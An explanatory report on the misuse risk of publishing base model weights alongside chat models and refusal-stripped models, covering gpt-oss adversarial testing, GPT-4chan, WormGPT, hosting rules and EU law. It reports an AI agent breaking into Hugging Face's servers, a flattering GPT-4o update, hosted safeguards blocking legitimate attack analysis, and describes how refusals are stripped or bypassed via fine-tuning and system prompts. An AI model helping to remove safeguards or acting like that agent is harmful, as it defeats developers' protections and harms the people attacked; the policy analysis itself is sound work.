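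A fraudulent letter contains very little that is specific to fraud. It needs a plausible voice, some sympathy or urgency, and a request for money, which honest letters from charities, landlords and relatives also contain. Even with every known scam removed from the corpus, the model would still be able to write a moving appeal from someone stranded abroad, because genuine appeals of that kind would remain in the training data.

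*Beyond Safe Data* uses an invented world of drugs and their effects to show how a model can assemble harmful output from harmless text. The researchers classed descriptions of what a drug does, including its side effects, as acceptable, and answers to requests for a drug that would cause a particular injury as harmful. They removed all the harmful text, which went from injury to drug, and trained a small model on the rest.

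The model worked out many of the harmful answers by reversing what it had learned. It gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the researchers forced the first word of its reply, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Real medicine is far more complicated than this invented world, but a filter for fraud would face the same trade-off, since it would have to remove a great deal of ordinary correspondence to remove the skill.

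The biology filter avoided most of that drawback because its subject is rare and has its own vocabulary. Using a list of technical terms, it could find nearly all the relevant papers while leaving more than nine tenths of the web alone. No such list exists for persuasion, because dishonest appeals use mostly common words. Many documents that quote real scams are also warnings to the public, which a developer would want to keep.

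Having to supply missing facts in the prompt also hinders a fraudster much less than someone who wants a dangerous technical procedure. The person seeking the procedure usually lacks the facts, and finding them is most of the work. A fraudster already knows the victim's name and the story to tell, and a propagandist knows which claim to push. Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-3 the main point of each article and a few unrelated examples. The model only had to write fluent prose, an ability that developers cannot filter out of a language model.

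## What releasing base weights adds to the risk

A fraudster who wants fluent letters has alternatives to a base model. Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models, hosts base models, chat models, and thousands of chat models whose refusals somebody has removed. The risk a developer adds by publishing base weights depends on how these options compare and on what a misuser could do without the release.

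### Base models, chat models and stripped chat models

Released chat models, stripped chat models and base models differ most in how often they refuse harmful requests. Released chat models refused roughly 85% to 100% of direct harmful requests in the comparisons described earlier. A stripped chat model is one that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses. A base model may refuse or comply depending on the examples in its prompt.

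A stripped chat model needs no such preparation. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers made a stripped version of the larger model, using extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

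The stripped versions that people share online vary more in how often they refuse. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports one uploader's claim that a model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The article also mentions tests by Anthropic in which a recent open-weight model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

Chat models are also much better than base models at following instructions, and they probably keep most of that skill when their refusals are removed, since Arditi and colleagues found almost no loss of other abilities. With a base model, the user has to supply examples and discard failed outputs.

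The gap is probably wider for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and taking in the result of each step before the next. Developers usually teach this in post-training. A base model has learned from text about people using computers, but nobody has trained it to complete tasks. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. If a task has twenty steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. There seems to be no published test of base and stripped models on the same agent tasks, so the size of the gap is unknown.

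| | Base model | Released chat model | Stripped chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help with harm | Varies with the prompt | Low on direct requests | High |
| Following instructions | Poor without examples | Good | Nearly as good as before stripping |
| Acting as an agent | Poor without further training | Good if post-training covered it | Mostly kept |
| Cost to the misuser | Time spent on prompts and bad output, or further training | Time spent getting round refusals | Very little if someone has shared a copy |

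All three cost about the same to run if they are the same size. Stripping the refusals from even a large chat model costs only a few dollars of computing, and someone who plans to misuse one can often download a model that others have already stripped. The stripped chat model is therefore the obvious choice for someone who wants an assistant that does not refuse.

### Marginal risk

Releasing a dangerous base model could add little risk if misusers already had something as good. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow.

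They propose six steps for assessing it. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. The fourth step is to find evidence of the risk that open models add. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend itself against this added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

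Phishing, the use of messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, shows why the early steps matter. Criminals have written these messages by hand for decades. Email filters and operating systems catch some of them, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that these defences apply whether a person or a model wrote the message. Showing that a model can write a phishing email is therefore little evidence of marginal risk until someone shows that more emails get through or more people fall for them.

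Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six of the analyses incomplete, though not necessarily mistaken. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who have no technical skill. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security weaknesses, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models.

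The second judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this search with open models. Models have since become much more capable. In the tests that 何 mentions, the open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. Exploiting a known weakness is a different task from finding a new one, but an assessment from early 2024 is no longer reliable for either task.

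For base weights, the answer depends heavily on what else is available. The marginal risk of a release can be written as

$$R(\text{existing tools and the release}) - R(\text{existing tools}),$$

where $R$ is the expected amount of harm. Suppose that a thousand people attempt a certain fraud. Working by hand, 100 of them succeed. With a base model 350 would, with a stripped chat model 400, and with both 410. If stripped chat models are already online, releasing the base model adds 10 successful frauds. If they are not, it adds 250.

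Likewise, if the base model were already public, the stripped chat model would add only 60. Each seems fairly harmless when the other is already public, yet together they add 310. Base weights do add little once stripped chat models exist, but that depends on which became available first as much as on the base models themselves.

### The case that base weights matter

Someone with base weights can train an assistant that doesn't refuse by collecting dialogues in which the Assistant always helps and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. This is a small job compared with pretraining. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 prices. For OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning used less than 0.02% as many tokens as pretraining. At the same cost per token, fine-tuning would cost less than $1,200. This comparison mixes two model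 families and ignores the work of collecting dialogues, but a developer who releases base weights is clearly giving away by far the most expensive part.

An assistant fine-tuned from a base model may refuse requests even if its fine-tuning data contains no examples of refusal, as 1a3orn's Catholic model sometimes did. A base model that already refuses most direct requests, like Qwen3.5-9B, may need examples of compliance with harmful requests before it stops refusing.

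This route also avoids any defence that the developer adds in post-training. At present that is a small advantage, because those defences are weak. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often report that their defences against harmful fine-tuning withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps. If someone invents a defence that makes a chat model's safeguards hard to remove, the base weights published with it will not have that defence. Progress in protecting chat models would therefore increase the marginal risk of publishing base weights.

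A base model may also have an advantage in variety, because it can write in many voices. Methods for removing refusals from a chat model are meant to leave its other behavior unchanged, so a chat model with its refusals removed probably keeps much of the Assistant's manner. A propagandist who wants fifty invented commenters to sound like different people might do better with a base model. Nobody seems to have compared the two on this, and the modified chat model might do well enough with good instructions about style.

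### GPT-4chan and WormGPT

The clearest case of someone building a harmful model from base weights is GPT-4chan, which involved no assistant model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and popular YouTuber, built it from GPT-J, a base model that the research group EleutherAI had released the year before. He trained GPT-J further on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extremist content. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that GPT-4chan posted on the board more than 30,000 times before Kilcher shut it off.

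He also put the weights on Hugging Face. A graduate student tried the model there with harmless tweets. One reply contained a racial slur, and another, apparently to a sentence about climate change, contained an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In the mixture formula, training on the board's posts raised the starting weight of the people who write there. GPT-4chan could produce hateful text after an ordinary sentence, whereas GPT-3 needed three conspiratorial examples in its prompt before it answered like a believer.

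The evidence about WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals in 2023, is weaker. The security company SlashNext, which had gained access to the tool, said it was "based on the GPTJ language model", according to the news site Security Affairs. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* gives the same account. But Sancho and Ciancaglini of Trend Micro, another security company, report that the seller's announcement promised support for "multiple AI models". WormGPT therefore probably used GPT-J, but perhaps other models too.

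SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice and called the results unsettling, but one email does not establish how well the tool worked. Licences cost 500 to 5,000 euros, according to Krebs on Security (2023), which suggests that the seller thought some criminals would pay for a model that did not refuse. The security company Sophos found that many members of criminal forums were sceptical of such tools, and reported that WormGPT's developers had shut the project down. Sancho and Ciancaglini add that some criminal chatbots might just be ChatGPT with a prompt that gets round its refusals, sold to gullible customers.

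Later sellers reused the name with different models. The Decoder describes one version that runs on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and another that sends requests to Grok, a chat model that xAI runs on its own servers. Both bypass the models' safeguards by changing the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Neither seller appears to have needed base weights, and the one using Grok needed no weights at all.

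GPT-J was two years old when WormGPT appeared, and it was far weaker than the chat models that later sellers used. Their switch to chat models is consistent with the earlier point that, for most tasks, a chat model whose refusals can be bypassed by prompting is more useful than a base model.

### The case that they add little

Demand for base weights is also low. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two V4 models on Hugging Face, each in a base and a post-trained version. A copy of the page from May shows 2.97 million downloads for the post-trained V4-Pro and 11,400 for its base version, a ratio of about 260 to 1. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures were 1.72 million and 11,900, or about 145 to 1.

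These figures measure popularity, and misuse needs very few downloads. Someone who turns a base model into a willing assistant can share it with thousands of others, who never download the original. Automated systems also fetch popular models repeatedly, which inflates the larger figures. The base version of V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes of memory (1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each), so most of its few downloaders could not run it at home. Still, the counts show that people who want a usable model overwhelmingly choose the post-trained one, and there is no obvious reason criminals would differ.

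People who want a model without refusals have many to choose from. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The number of distinct stripped models is presumably much lower, because uploaders choose the tags themselves and the same chat model can appear in many slightly different versions, but a misuser needs only one good model.

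It is also unclear how many people use stripped models for harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told the publication that most demand comes from legitimate research, though he has an interest in saying so. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in distributing the models freely but agrees that they help security staff investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Their disagreement is about stripped models in general, and none of the three appears to treat base models as a separate problem.

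When a developer publishes a chat model and its base version together, the base weights probably add little risk. Almost anyone can remove the chat model's refusals, or download a copy without them, and get a better assistant than the base model would make. This argument fails if the developer publishes only the base weights of a model that is much better than other open models. A misuser would then have no comparable chat model to modify, and the base weights would account for the whole increase in risk. The argument would also weaken if refusals became hard to remove from chat models.

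### What researchers gain

A release decision involves benefits as well as marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues list five benefits of open weights: more people can decide how a model should behave, companies can build products on it without handing over their data, scientists can study it, outsiders can check it, and the market depends less on a few suppliers. They note that their framework does not weigh these benefits against the risks and cannot account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

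Most of the five apply equally to chat weights. For example, after an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with models that other companies host, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that the staff then ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on their own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Open weights helped here, but base weights were not involved.

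Researchers gain more from base weights in particular. Qi and colleagues could measure how little safety training changes a model's behavior after the first few tokens only because Meta and Google had published both the base and safety-trained versions of their models. Kissane and colleagues needed both versions to find out whether refusals start in pretraining. Researchers need base weights for most studies of what post-training does, since they have to know what the model was like before.

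Some research also needs a model that will write unpleasant things. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Park and others that simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech. The project used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech. Kang and colleagues want base models for similar reasons. A chat model with its refusals removed might write the insults, but it would be worse at simulating a varied group of people.

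Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies with closed models retire them regularly. OpenAI has retired davinci, the base model that Goldstein and colleagues used to write propaganda, so nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment on the same weights. For some questions, researchers also need a model's training text, which few developers publish. One such question is whether a base model refuses because its training text included chatbot transcripts.

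### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with the weights. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but that is a poor measure of the risk from open weights because an attacker can change the model first. Wallace and colleagues therefore modified gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker would.

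The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on questions from the field and let it use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

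The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model with closed weights, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, which it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for "High" risk. On four outside tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

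The researchers had not fine-tuned the competing open models, so their comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, and therefore the risk added by releasing it. But on a new test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models even before fine-tuning, and the researchers accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

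Comparing each release with the best open model already available can also let small increases in risk accumulate. If every developer accepts a 3% increase over the last model, the risk is 34% higher after ten releases, even though none of the ten looked significant. The comparison with o3 and the fixed "High" threshold partly guard against this, because they stay the same when another company releases a model.

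The tests also indicate that OpenAI gained little protection by withholding the base weights. Its researchers removed nearly all refusals without them, and Jack Morris soon built an approximate base version of the smaller model. Withholding base weights may still slow misusers down and leave them with a worse model, but it cannot prevent much misuse if the chat weights are public.

Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They recommend making it standard practice. For a developer that plans to publish base weights, the natural test would be to train the base model into the most capable willing assistant possible, because a refusal rate on bare requests would reveal little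 about what an attacker could do.

### Releasing a model in stages

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers start with partial access, so that they can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans before an open release, which is irreversible. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than 3 million times a month.

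Some researchers are looking for options that fall between a hosted service and open weights. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs most of the network and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. This slows the model down because the two parts must communicate for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the base version of V4-Pro has tens of thousands of times as many.

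Hosted access to a base model would be enough for experiments like Goldstein's, which needed only the model's output. Researchers who study activations or retrain the model need the weights, and they gain the most from base versions. Filtering the pretraining text is a safeguard that remains after the weights are released, but the biology experiments showed that it works better for rare facts than for fraud or propaganda.

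### Hosting rules

Websites that distribute models have some control over how easy the models are to find after release. Hugging Face had no content policy suited to GPT-4chan when Kilcher uploaded it in 2022. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, objected to the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale quote an anonymous user who complained that "a model is a tool". The basic difficulty for a host is that the same weights could help someone study hate speech or produce it.

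The site now has a policy that forbids developing or distributing models designed to damage systems, gain access without permission or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a modified model whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The uploader's other models stayed up, including some described as unrestricted, as did other people's models that were openly meant for attacks.

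A rule about what a model is designed for works best when the uploader states a harmful purpose. An ordinary base model has no such purpose, so a host has no reason to remove it under this rule, even though a user could use it for the same harm. Chat models stripped of their safeguards are a harder case, because their makers removed the safeguards deliberately but can say they did it for research. Andy Arditi, who led the study that found the refusal direction, has called for a middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits left.

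Enforcement is also difficult. Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to identify violations among so many models, and that testing how each one behaves under tampering would be expensive. Methods that trace a modified model to its original from the weights alone could help hosts find copies of a banned model. But removing a model only makes it harder to find, because people who already have the files can keep using and sharing them.

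### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. It defines such a model by how general it is and how wide a range of tasks it can perform, so a base model can qualify without any training as an assistant. The Act has no separate category for base models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats the main pretraining run and all later work by the same developer as parts of one model's life cycle. A developer that publishes a base model and its chat version would therefore normally account for them as one model under these rules.

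The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models it classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. Developers of those models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not explicitly require these tests to include the base version.

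People who strip the refusals from a chat model or fine-tune a base model will rarely take on these duties themselves. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and stripping refusals takes far less.
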